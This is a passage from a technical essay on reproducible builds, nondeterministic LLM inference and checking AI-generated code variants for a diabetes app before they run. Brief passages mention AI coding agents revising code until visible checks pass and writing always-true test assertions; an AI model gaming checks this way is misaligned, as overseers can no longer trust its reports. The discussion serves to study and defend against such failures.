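For a reproducible build, the maker publishes the source with a list of the exact compiler, libraries and settings. Someone else recreates that environment, builds the program and compares its digest with that of the maker's program. If an attacker tampered with the maker's build system, the digests differ.

Most differences have innocent causes. Build tools write the current time into files, pack files in whatever order the disk lists them, or include the name of the developer's home folder. Language settings affect the output too, and jobs that run in parallel may finish in a different order. When Debian, a version of Linux, first rebuilt its packages on a large scale in 2013, 24% were reproducible. After a decade of small repairs, the figure is about 96% under controlled conditions. In a test of 4,000 packages from Maven, the main package system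 for Java, Benedetti and colleagues (2025) raised the share they could reproduce from 2.1% to 92.6% just by setting a fixed timestamp.

Agreement between independent builders is stronger evidence than one person repeating a build. SLSA reserves the term "verified reproducible" for a program that two or more independent systems have built. But if all of those systems run the same flawed software, an attacker can compromise every one. Independent rebuilding also fails to detect malicious code already in the source or a library, because every builder will include it. For closed-source software, outside builders need access to the source, which for the diabetes app would mean giving them code written around individual patients.

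Where nobody rebuilds the program, a signed provenance record can still give some assurance. The current version of the specification, 1.2, has four levels for builds, which SLSA's *Build* sets out:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a provenance record, which catches honest mistakes but is easy to forge.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build system to create and sign the record, so that users can detect tampering after the build.
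- **Level 3** also requires the system to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach, which protects against tampering during the build.

An attack on 11 May 2026 exploited the gap between the last two levels. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages. As SLSA (2026) explains, the attackers first planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later used. That code took a signing credential from the build machine's memory. The malicious packages carried valid signatures, and their provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. The build system met only Level 2, although several reports said the packages had met Level 3. Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. An independent rebuilder would not have shared the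 poisoned cache, so it would have produced a different file.

A company that regenerates software needs the same isolation. Generators often run code they have just written to test it, and they may reuse components they wrote for somebody else. If one patient's code can alter the store of reusable components or read the signing key, a signed record is poor evidence about anyone's variant.

### What code generators do to rebuilding

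SLSA defines *source* as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. By that definition, a variant is build output rather than source, even if it is readable JavaScript. Its source is the generator's instructions and the patient's request. To reproduce the variant in the strict sense, the company would have to generate the same code again from those.

Code generators much simpler than AI already make it difficult to rebuild a program. Google and Oracle both rebuild popular Java packages on their own systems so that customers don't have to trust the original developers' machines. Dietrich and Hassanshahi compared the source files that accompany the rebuilt and original packages, ignoring comments and formatting. They studied 28 packages, in 85 releases, whose sources still differed. In 25 of the packages, the differences came at least partly from tools that write or modify code during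 the build. In the other three, the rebuilders had picked the wrong commit (saved state of the code).

Many of the differences were trivial. In Netty, a networking library, one build wrote seven characters of the commit identifier into the program and the other wrote ten. Undertow, a web server, contained the time of the build. A case involving ANTLR, which generates parsers from a grammar, was more troubling. Dietrich and Hassanshahi built the same package ten times and found that the order of the generated parser's checks varied, which could change its behaviour if a check has side effects. For 23 of the 28 packages, at least one source file did not exist in the project's repository, so nobody could have reviewed it there.

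The researchers selected packages whose sources differed, so the study cannot show how often code generators cause problems. But it shows that a program can fail to reproduce even when its code comes from a generator that follows fixed rules. The researchers suggest labelling generated code with the generator's name, version and relevant configuration, and leaving out the date. The version record above labels variants this way.

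They also describe a weaker test than identical bits, for when exact reproduction fails. A tool can treat two programs as equivalent if they differ only in ways known not to affect behaviour. No tool can recognise every pair of programs that behave alike, so a conservative tool will sometimes report a difference that doesn't affect behaviour, but it should never call two programs equivalent when they behave differently. The diabetes company could use such a test to group its 520,000 variants. If 30 of the 40 complaints came from programs with an equivalent reminder function, engineers could examine that function first.

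### Why the same prompt gives different code

A language model writes code one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. The *temperature* setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which should make the same prompt produce the same code every time but often doesn't.

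The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that results vary in ordinary model use because a graphics chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical bits every time.

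Other customers' requests can affect the model's output unpredictably. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a *batch*, whose size varies with traffic. The software that does the arithmetic splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, because some splits are faster for small batches and others for large ones. Changing the split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. The model may then pick a different token, which affects everything it writes afterwards.

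Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

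They then rewrote the arithmetic so that it always adds the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch, a property called *batch invariance*. With the new code, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the standard software.

The Feynman prompt asked for prose, and the two birthplaces mean nearly the same thing. A changed token in code may also be harmless, such as a different variable name, or it may determine whether a chart marks a reading of exactly 70 as low. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often such changes matter. The researchers gave models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using otherwise unmodified standard software. For one model, the text of the solution changed on 790 problems, but the final answer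 changed on only 33. For a second model, the figures were 484 and 16. Changes in text may affect a program's behaviour more often than a maths answer, because many different derivations lead to the same number.

### Three ways to recover a variant

One option is to make the generator deterministic and run it again. Detent is a system for doing this, and its designers define exactly what has to stay the same. They write the model's output as a function:

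y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model, D the hardware and serving software, T a fixed set of choices about how to do the arithmetic, and B the state of the batch. Inference is batch-invariant if changing B never changes the output y. With batch-invariant inference, a maker can use a temperature above zero and still get the same output if it also records the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes the random choice of tokens but doesn't remove the numerical differences, so both batch invariance and a recorded seed are necessary.

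Deterministic inference now slows software down less than it did. After Thinking Machines published its method, the developers of the serving engine SGLang built a faster version, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the SGLang version's overhead at about 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in engines of this kind, a single request that needs determinism can slow down every other request in its batch, cutting total throughput by 56%. It suggests this is one reason companies have mostly limited deterministic inference to debugging and verification. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes any part that does not match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. In November, Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17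 times that of the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

At that price, cost is no longer a good reason to refuse. The greater difficulty is that x, s, M, D and T must all match. Detent's guarantee applies only within one deployment, so the company would have to preserve the model, the type of graphics chip, the serving software and the settings for as long as it might need to investigate a complaint. A company that rents its model cannot do this alone. The prompt also includes whatever the generator read while it worked. The Google system that writes web pages can run searches and make images, so an identical rerun needs the original results of both. These methods are also only for text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested equivalent for models that generate images, so there is little hope of replaying a Solaris session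 from its inputs. A screen recording would be more dependable.

The second option, which is much simpler, is to keep the code that the model wrote and treat it as the source from then on. The random part of the process is over, so an ordinary reproducible build can recreate the program from that code. An A2UI message or a plain web page may not need a build, in which case the company needs only the file and the matching base. The diabetes app produces 104 GB of variants in a year, which is less than one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up (about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter).

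A discussion on the Linux news site LWN provides another reason to keep the code. In March, excors (2026), in *Preferred form of modification*, argued that the input to a coding assistant is not a meaningful thing to modify. The assistant combines several model sessions with web searches, files and the user's replies, so publishing the input would be like distributing a picture as a list of brush strokes. Another reader objected that vector graphics work in much that way and are very useful. A third replied that a vector format has formally defined rules, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a change to a prompt will do. The third reader's argument is stronger, since an engineer who wants to fix one line of the nurse's reminder screen needs the code that contains it.

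The third option is to keep a signed provenance record and discard the code. Bourg (2026) and Piotr Karwasz debated the value of such records in May on a mailing list for Apache Commons, a collection of Java libraries. Karwasz argued that signed provenance lets people decide whether to trust a program before they spend time rebuilding it. Bourg preferred to fix the remaining obstacles to reproducibility and have several people, or an automated process, compare digests. Bourg thought the records were "a lot of paperwork for little benefit" unless they had a practical use. Karwasz acknowledged that nothing yet did more with the records than check them.

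If the company discovers that its instructions were faulty between 3 and 9 June, signed records are enough to identify every affected patient. At 2 kB each, 10 million records a day take up 20 GB, a hundredth of the storage needed for the variants. But for the patient who dismissed her warning, the record would show only which generator produced her screen, so the company could not view or restore the screen.

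The diabetes company should therefore store the generated source and sign a record of where it came from. A bill splitter that is deleted after one use needs little more than the record, and perhaps not even that. Deterministic inference is worth adding where someone distrusts the company's account. A stored file and a matching digest from the patient's phone can show what ran, but an auditor who reruns the generator and gets the same bits can also confirm that the generator wrote the code and that no employee changed it afterwards.

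### Different bits on purpose

Security engineers sometimes deliberately give every user a different program. Many attacks depend on knowing where a piece of code sits in memory, and if all copies are identical, an attack that works on one works on all. Operating systems therefore load programs at unpredictable addresses, which Dietrich and Hassanshahi mention as one limit on reproducibility. Some experimental compilers go further and vary the program itself in ways users should not notice. They produce copies from the same source that have functions in a different order, data in different places or extra instructions that do nothing.

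When each user's copy is compiled differently, the maker cannot publish one digest for all users to check against, and a memory address in a crash report means something different for each user. The usual solution is to let a random seed control all the compiler's choices, so that the maker can rebuild a user's exact copy from the source, the compiler version and that user's seed. Testers can also do most of their work once, because the compiler is allowed to make only changes that preserve the program's meaning.

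Change control can evidently work without identical bits. The company could treat each variant in the same way up to a point, since a stored source and a fixed compiler allow it to rebuild any patient's program. But the variants share no reviewed source. When a compiler moves a function, its designers have a general argument that the result still does what the source specifies, although compilers have bugs. There is no such argument for a language model that rewrites the nurse's reminders, because the new code is supposed to behave differently, and it has to differ in the right way.

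### Proof of origin

A successful rebuild proves that a program came from a particular source by a particular process. For ordinary software, this is useful mainly because people have already examined the source. If a hospital knows that reviewers approved the code for version 4.1 and that its copy was built from that code, it can rely on the review.

Knowing where a program came from gives less assurance when nobody has examined its source. Suppose the company reruns its generator under deterministic conditions and gets exactly the screen that the patient saw on Tuesday, with the word "Now" above an hour-old reading. The match rules out tampering and gives engineers a reproducible fault to study. It does not show that the screen is correct, because a deterministic generator will reproduce a misleading label just as exactly as a correct one. SLSA's levels likewise do not cover code quality.

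Reproduction can create false confidence. If three independent laboratories rebuild the variant and get the same digest, people may mistake their agreement for three favourable reviews, even though none of the laboratories checked whether the reading was current.

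## Checking each variant before it runs

To keep the misleading "Now" from reaching the patient, the company needs a *checker*, a separate program that examines what each variant does and accepts or rejects it before it runs. With a good checker, the company no longer has to trust the generator, which may be a huge model that nobody fully understands and that its vendor replaces every few months. The checker can be a short, ordinary program in the shared base that engineers read, test and rarely change.

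Checking each variant before it runs works because a solution is often easier to check than to find. A Sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. A model may need several drafts to fit a nurse's rota and two large buttons on one screen, but a few lines of code can confirm that no two elements overlap. Checking a year's 520,000 variants at one second each takes about 144 hours of computer time, compared with 86,700 hours of human review.

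If a checker rejects a good variant, the patient keeps the old screen while the generator produces another. Accepting a bad variant is worse because the patient then uses it. The company also needs evidence that the checker itself works. In aviation rules, this is called tool qualification.

### Types and policies

The quickest checks examine a variant's code without running it. A type check confirms that each part of the program receives the right kind of data, such as a number rather than a word. A policy check looks for forbidden actions, such as network requests. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a structural check on generated programs took under 10 milliseconds per component, so a user would not notice the wait.

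The results of such checks can hold for every run. For example, if the code has no way to make a network request, no input can trigger one. In JavaScript, the policy must also forbid turning text into new code, or a program could build the request while running. But these checks miss errors in what the data means, such as treating an hour-old glucose reading as current, because both readings have the same type.

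### Tests that the model writes

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. They can catch errors in what the program does, but only on those inputs. Nobody can write tests by hand for every variant, so the model has to write them too.

Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari (2026), in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve*, built a system that adds functions to a program while it is running. It works as follows:

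1. A dispatcher looks for an existing function that meets the user's request. If it finds none, it turns the request into a function name and a short requirement.
2. The model writes tests from the requirement, then writes a function to pass them.
3. The system runs the tests. The model reads the results and either accepts the function or sends it back to step 2 with feedback.
4. The model reads the accepted function and writes more tests for edge cases and error handling.
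5. The system runs these tests in a separate process with a 30-second timeout, and the model again accepts the function or sends it back.
6. The system adds the accepted function to the running program, without a restart, and uses it to answer the request.

SelfEvolve stops after six unsuccessful rounds. Fahim and colleagues ran it five times on each of 11 tasks. Four tasks added a function to an existing codebase of 577 to 783 lines, three built on functions SelfEvolve had generated earlier, and four processed data files. The researchers graded the results with tests they wrote themselves. SelfEvolve succeeded in 51 of 55 runs (92.7%), while AutoGen, the best of three other systems, succeeded in 17. Without the early test stage, SelfEvolve succeeded in 40 of 55 runs (72.7%) and needed an average of 4.7 rounds instead of 2.2.

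The success rate is weak evidence about current models because the study covered only eleven tasks and used GPT-4.1, which is now old. The finding that early tests help is more durable. The model also decides whether its own function has passed, and a newer model would not fix that weakness. A line of fixed code could make the decision instead, since the test runner already reports success or failure in a form that code can read. The 92.7% figure also doesn't distinguish functions that the system wrongly accepted from those it never finished, although only the wrongly accepted ones would reach a user.

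SelfEvolve does not check whether a new function breaks existing ones. Fahim and colleagues leave such regression testing to future work and intend SelfEvolve for consumer software, not safety-critical systems.

Users rarely write precise requirements. The system in *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) starts from requests such as "I want to discover people to connect with". It guesses who is making the request and why, without asking the user, and turns its interpretation into acceptance criteria. One criterion is that a user with no connections gets an empty list. The system then passes the criteria to SelfEvolve's test-and-code stages.

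The researchers wrote 72 requests for 18 synthetic projects and ran each request four times with each system, again using GPT-4.1. ReqEvolve succeeded in 257 of 288 runs (89.2%), compared with 203 (70.5%) for SpecFix, which repairs ambiguous specifications before generating code. Without its requirements stage, ReqEvolve is essentially SelfEvolve, and that version succeeded in 163 runs (56.6%). The first study used different tasks and grading, but the drop from its 92.7% suggests that much of SelfEvolve's earlier success depended on precise requests.

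An AI judge graded these runs against two to four yes-or-no criteria per request. A researcher regraded 267 results from the three systems and agreed with the judge on 82.8% of them. The 17.2% disagreement rate is larger than ReqEvolve's 10.8% failure rate, so the exact score deserves little weight, though the gap between the systems is probably real. The researchers attributed 20 of the 31 failures to the model writing incorrect code from correct requirements. In 14, the code didn't use classes or functions that it should have. In five, the judge had rejected working code.

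Fahim and Ferrari would let the person who requested a new function use it immediately, while developers inspect the code and logs before anyone else gets it. That seems reasonable for a feature that suggests friends. They exclude medical devices and aviation from their proposal.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose a doctor counts readings below 70 as low, but the model's code treats 70 as low too. If the model also writes a test that checks whether the chart marks a reading of exactly 70, the test passes even though the chart is wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues more generally that code and tests based on the same interpretation can agree and both be wrong. Adding more tests based on that interpretation doesn't help.

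Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the answer most of the programs gave. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, they fail together on one in a million. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-interception program without communicating. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026).

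Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. These were then run on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Different agents made this mistake, in all three languages.

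Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. If program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ, independence predicts that the number of tests both fail will average

E = Fᵢ × Fⱼ ÷ T

If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share about 1.2 failures on average. The real programs shared more, especially on edge cases. Letting five programs vote raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

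Tests can inherit mistakes even more directly, because a model often reads the code before writing the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, choosing the hardest fault to detect for each task. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. This supports SelfEvolve's early test stage but casts doubt on its later one, in which the model writes tests from the finished function. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug by failing on that code and passing on the corrected version.

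An AI agent's tests can miss a fault when they share a mistake with the code, but this explains only some missed faults. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that AI agents had tested themselves but that failed independent checks. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unverified assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both. Its program passed all the agent's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

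Asking another model to judge a variant helps less than it might seem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, particularly when the answer came from a model in their own family.

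Models rarely write empty tests just to pass them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports that 0.06% of the 261,566 tests one model wrote contained an assertion that is always true. Voting also helps, even when the programs are not fully independent. In the missile experiment, a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

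Stricter tests don't fully solve the problem either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from specifications alone. Depending on the model, the suites caught 13% to 84% of wrong programs, but they passed the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time. A company that used such a suite to check screens would reject many good ones, and engineers might then loosen the tests.

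### Comparing with a program that already works

A more promising remedy is to take the expected answers from somewhere other than the model. If an older program already does the job, the checker can run it and the new variant on the same inputs and compare the results. The check takes as long as running both programs, which is four seconds for 20 inputs if each run takes a tenth of a second.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well such checks work when an AI model repairs a program after a change to the programming language or database it depends on. For example, a new release may print a priority as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH" without reporting an error. Across 52 test tasks, checks on typical inputs let through 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check wrongly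 rejected only 1.0% of correct repairs. The old program supplied the expected answers.

When the researchers had models write the test inputs, the models' tests were no worse at catching their own mistakes than at catching other models' mistakes. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence. The evidence covers only four model families and one prompt, and the setup probably helped, since a model that chooses only the input cannot write its misunderstanding into the expected answer. The method was weaker against the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6-luna. When that model wrote whole programs, few of them ran cleanly but were wrong, and the unusual input failed to catch 48.1% of those.

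Singla and Davis (2026) used existing behaviour as the standard on a larger scale. Software projects often import a large package to use a small part of it. Singla and Davis had Claude Opus write replacements containing only what each project needed. They write their goal as

π(L) ≡ π(P)

where P is the original package, L is the local replacement, and π keeps only the behaviour that the project can observe. The two may therefore differ in anything the project never uses.

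The study replaced each of nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages with new code in 20 projects. Before the replacement, the 180 projects passed 64,634 tests and other checks. Afterwards they passed 64,477, or 99.8%, and the interfaces of the new code were 93% smaller on average. However, 14 of the 180 projects (7.8%) failed at least one check that they had passed before. This figure is more useful than the share of checks passed, because users experience whole programs. Most failures involved subtle behaviour, such as how lodash, a general-purpose library, copies nested objects.

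The checks measured success, but the agent could also see them and keep revising its code until it passed. Behaviour the checks did not cover may therefore have changed unnoticed. Singla and Davis recommend human review and more testing against the original package.

For a personalised app, a reference program is useful only for checking what should stay the same. The nurse's new reminders should differ from the old ones, but the weekly summary should still give the correct number of low readings, so fixed code can count them and compare its total with the variant's. The checker can also use requests to find unusual inputs to test, as Chen and colleagues did with release notes. For example, if the nurse asks for reminders that follow the rota, the checker should try a shift that runs past midnight. These checks will still miss any fault in the reference program.

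### Machine-checked proof

Tests and comparisons cover only some inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code* for running programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's checker derives from the program a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. It then checks that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof establishes this statement. If someone has made the program unsafe, no proof can pass this check. The producer has the harder job of finding the proof. Checking it took 1 to 3 milliseconds for small programs that filter network traffic.

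*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, applies a similar idea to compilers. Engineers check after each run that the compiler's output means the same as its input, instead of proving that the compiler always works. The method suits a generator that nobody can prove correct, but it needs an input with an exact meaning. A checker could compare a screen with a formal description of it, but not with the sentence "make my reminders follow my rota".

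AI models can now write programs and proofs about them, but how useful a proof is depends on the statement it proves. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs through an existing pipeline based on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true when a function finishes. For these programs, the verifier had confirmed little more than being well-formed and certain to finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

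The other 98.1% may still have been correct, and some of their proofs may have been useful, since a program can contain a good postcondition without referring to a separate specification. The pipeline's prompt also didn't ask for postconditions. But calling these programs "verified" in a summary of results is misleading.

A program whose postconditions mention the specification can still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline rejects any program whose postconditions never mention it, yet 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of Rust problems and 14.8% in a second, harder set failed hidden tests. In their example, the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be non-negative, so a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof. On the harder set, only 535 of 6,870 attempts produced a verified program that also passed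 the tests.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test still did the wrong thing on some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

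The usual fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. In one issue, for example, a chart cut off some of its data. The correct specification requires the chart's boundary to enclose every point and each side of the boundary to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a boundary a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification.

Verification also has a gap between the proof and the running program. Ma and colleagues' tools often verify a version of the patch written in another language, so the researchers also had to check that this version matched the Python. Their checks included running both on at least 100,000 generated inputs, which gives strong evidence that the two match but does not prove it.

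Stating what to prove is hard for a model that handles a new issue each time. It is easier for a company that wants the same few properties in every variant, because clinicians and engineers can write those specifications once and review them carefully. The time needed to find a proof is harder to control. Checking a finished proof is quick, but finding one may take many attempts, and an automatic solver may time out. The company could allow a few seconds and keep the old screen if the solver finds no proof by then.

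### Which evidence survives a change

Rerunning every test and proof after each change would waste time, but relying on old results can be dangerous. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) proposes a way to decide which old results to keep.

An *obligation* is a property that must hold after the change. *Evidence* is the result of an earlier check, such as a passed test or a proof, and it applies to an exact version of the program under stated conditions. Rules determine how pieces of evidence combine. The *closure* of a set of evidence is everything that follows from it: start with the obligations that the evidence establishes directly, add whatever the rules allow, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set of evidence S is sufficient if

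R ⊆ Cn(S)

where R is the set of obligations and Cn(S) is the closure. An *assurance envelope* is the cheapest sufficient set. Sometimes none exists. One Rust program in the study passed every check on single events but failed a check on sequences of events, so no selection of its evidence could support a change that depended on sequences.

Some conclusions need several pieces of evidence together. In another of Goswami's cases, a system is safe only if it detects invalid actions and its verdict controls whether they go ahead. The diabetes app's checker must meet both conditions too, because it can't protect users if a variant can run without being checked. When Goswami simplified the rules so that either piece of evidence alone was enough, the method selected insufficient evidence in 135 of 267 benchmark tasks.

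The game Pong, in which a ball bounces between two paddles, shows how old evidence can remain valid and still be inadequate. A new requirement said that at least half of the ball's speed had to be horizontal:

|vₓ| ÷ √(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≥ 0.5

The existing program failed with a score of 0.481. All 21 of its tests still passed, because none covered the new requirement. After a repair, it scored 0.500. The old tests were still good evidence for the old requirements, but the envelope needed one new piece of evidence for the new requirement.

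Finding an envelope typically took under 20 milliseconds, even with 500 pieces of evidence, although the search timed out on some problems with many alternative routes to a conclusion. People still have to supply the obligations and the rules, which is harder. Goswami tested new requirements on an unchanged program but did not test the loss of evidence when code changes. For a regenerated screen, the safest rule is that evidence about a variant expires when its digest changes, and evidence about a part of the shared base lasts until that part changes.

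### Two proofs for the diabetes app

Suppose the generator builds a new home screen from the catalogue. Before the screen runs, the company wants to prove that the dose calculator is unchanged and that every displayed number keeps its unit.

A matching digest shows that the calculator's code is the same, but a variant could still alter the settings that the calculator uses. To rule this out, engineers can use a *frame condition*, which states what a piece of code may change and guarantees that everything else stays the same. For each function f that a variant may call, they prove once that

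D(f(s)) = D(s)

where s is the state of the app and D(s) is the part of it that contains the calculator and the patient's treatment settings. If no single call changes that part, no series of calls can. For each new variant, the checker then only has to confirm that every call is on the approved list and that the variant has no other way to write to the app's memory.

Frame conditions are easy to get wrong. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a C function that adds two numbers from a list and stores the total wherever the caller chooses. For 3 and 5, the total should be 8. But if the caller chooses the location of the 5, the function first copies the 3 over it, then adds 3 and 3 to get 6. An earlier tool had generated a frame condition that permitted this call, and the verifier reported a full proof. Zhou and colleagues' system adds the missing requirement that the two locations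 be separate. It produced error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real C programs. In the diabetes app, the function that saves the patient's text size must always write to the same location, because a variant that could choose the location could overwrite the carbohydrate ratio.

For the units, the checker goes through the screen's components and enforces three rules:

- Readings, doses and amounts of carbohydrate may appear only in a component that takes both the value and the unit from the shared base.
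- Other text may not contain digits.
- The variant may choose between mg/dL and mmol/L, but the component does the conversion.

A glucose reading of 112 mg/dL is about 6.2 mmol/L. Without the conversion rule, a screen could convert the number but keep the old unit, showing 6.2 mg/dL, which looks like a medical emergency. Engineers prove once that the component always draws the right unit beside the value and that no layout can cut the unit off, so any screen that puts all its numbers inside such components will show each one with its unit.

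The company can divide the work between proofs about the base and quick checks on each variant:

| Evidence | New variant on the same base | New version of the renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that approved functions leave the calculator and settings alone | Keep | Keep if those functions and their access are unchanged |
| Check that the variant calls only approved functions | Run again | Keep if the list is unchanged |
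| Proof that the component draws each value with its unit | Keep | Prove again |
| Check that numbers appear only in that component | Run again | Keep if the catalogue is unchanged |

An empty screen would satisfy both properties, just as a program with no postcondition can pass verification, so the company must also require the home screen to display the latest reading. It should also test the checker on deliberately faulty screens, such as one with a missing unit and one with "112" typed in as fixed text. Ma and colleagues similarly test their specifications by making small changes to correct programs and confirming that most of the altered versions fail.

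The digit rule will reject some harmless text, such as "Type 1 diabetes", and miss numbers written as words, such as "one hundred and twelve". A list of approved phrases would fix both problems but allow less personalisation.

A more dangerous error can get through because the permitted scope lets the generator change the shortcuts for the patient's usual meals. Suppose the generator labels a shortcut "Small breakfast" but sets it to enter 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 30. The calculator is untouched and the amount has its unit, so the screen passes the check. The calculator then allows 9 units of insulin for the meal instead of 3, and the 6 extra units would lower the patient's glucose by 180 mg/dL. To prevent this, the shared base has to store each meal's name and amount together, and the checker has to reject any shortcut that separates them.

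## Testing the generator by sampling its output

A checker can catch a fault such as the mislabelled "Small breakfast" shortcut only after somebody has thought of it and written a rule against it. To find faults nobody has thought of, the company has to examine finished variants. It can't examine all 520,000 a year, but it can examine a sample and use the results to judge the generator. It would then be approving the process that makes the programs, whereas change control normally approves each program.

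### Validating a process that nobody can fully inspect

Factories have long worked this way. A maker of hip implants can't confirm that a sealed implant is sterile without opening the package, so it shows that its sterilising process works and then tightly controls that process.

Medical-device rules require this. The older US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), applied wherever later inspection and testing could not fully verify the results of a process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) brought an international standard, ISO 13485, into the US rules on 2 February. Clause 7.5.6 of the standard, quoted in BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, covers any production process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" afterwards, so that faults appear only in use. The words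 "is not" cover the generator, because the company could pay 48 people to read every variant but doesn't.

FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) defines validating a process as establishing by objective evidence that it consistently gives results that meet their specifications. Manufacturers must assess any change in equipment, procedure or staff to decide how much of the validation to repeat. For a generator, the equivalent changes are to the model version, instructions, tools or settings. FDA also warns that manufacturers cannot validate a process until its development is complete. This is a problem for a company whose engineers edit the generator's instructions every few days.

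The analogy with factory testing is weakest for the shortcuts that save factories the most effort. A maker can test a moulding machine at its highest and lowest permitted temperatures and assume that the temperatures in between are safe. Patients' requests have no highest and lowest values, and software can fail on one input while working on all similar inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give this lack of continuity as a reason why software is harder to validate than most machinery. Factories also test the first and last items of a run and accept everything in between if both pass. This works for a machine that drifts slowly out of adjustment, but a generator can produce one bad screen between two good ones.

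Every sterile implant also has to meet the same specification, but each patient asks for something different. Regulators may well treat writing new code as design, which has its own rules, so the company can make better use of the manufacturing clause as a method than as a legal route. The closest match in FDA's guide covers devices made individually, for which an extensive review of production data, together with product testing, can serve as a type of validation.

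### How many variants to examine

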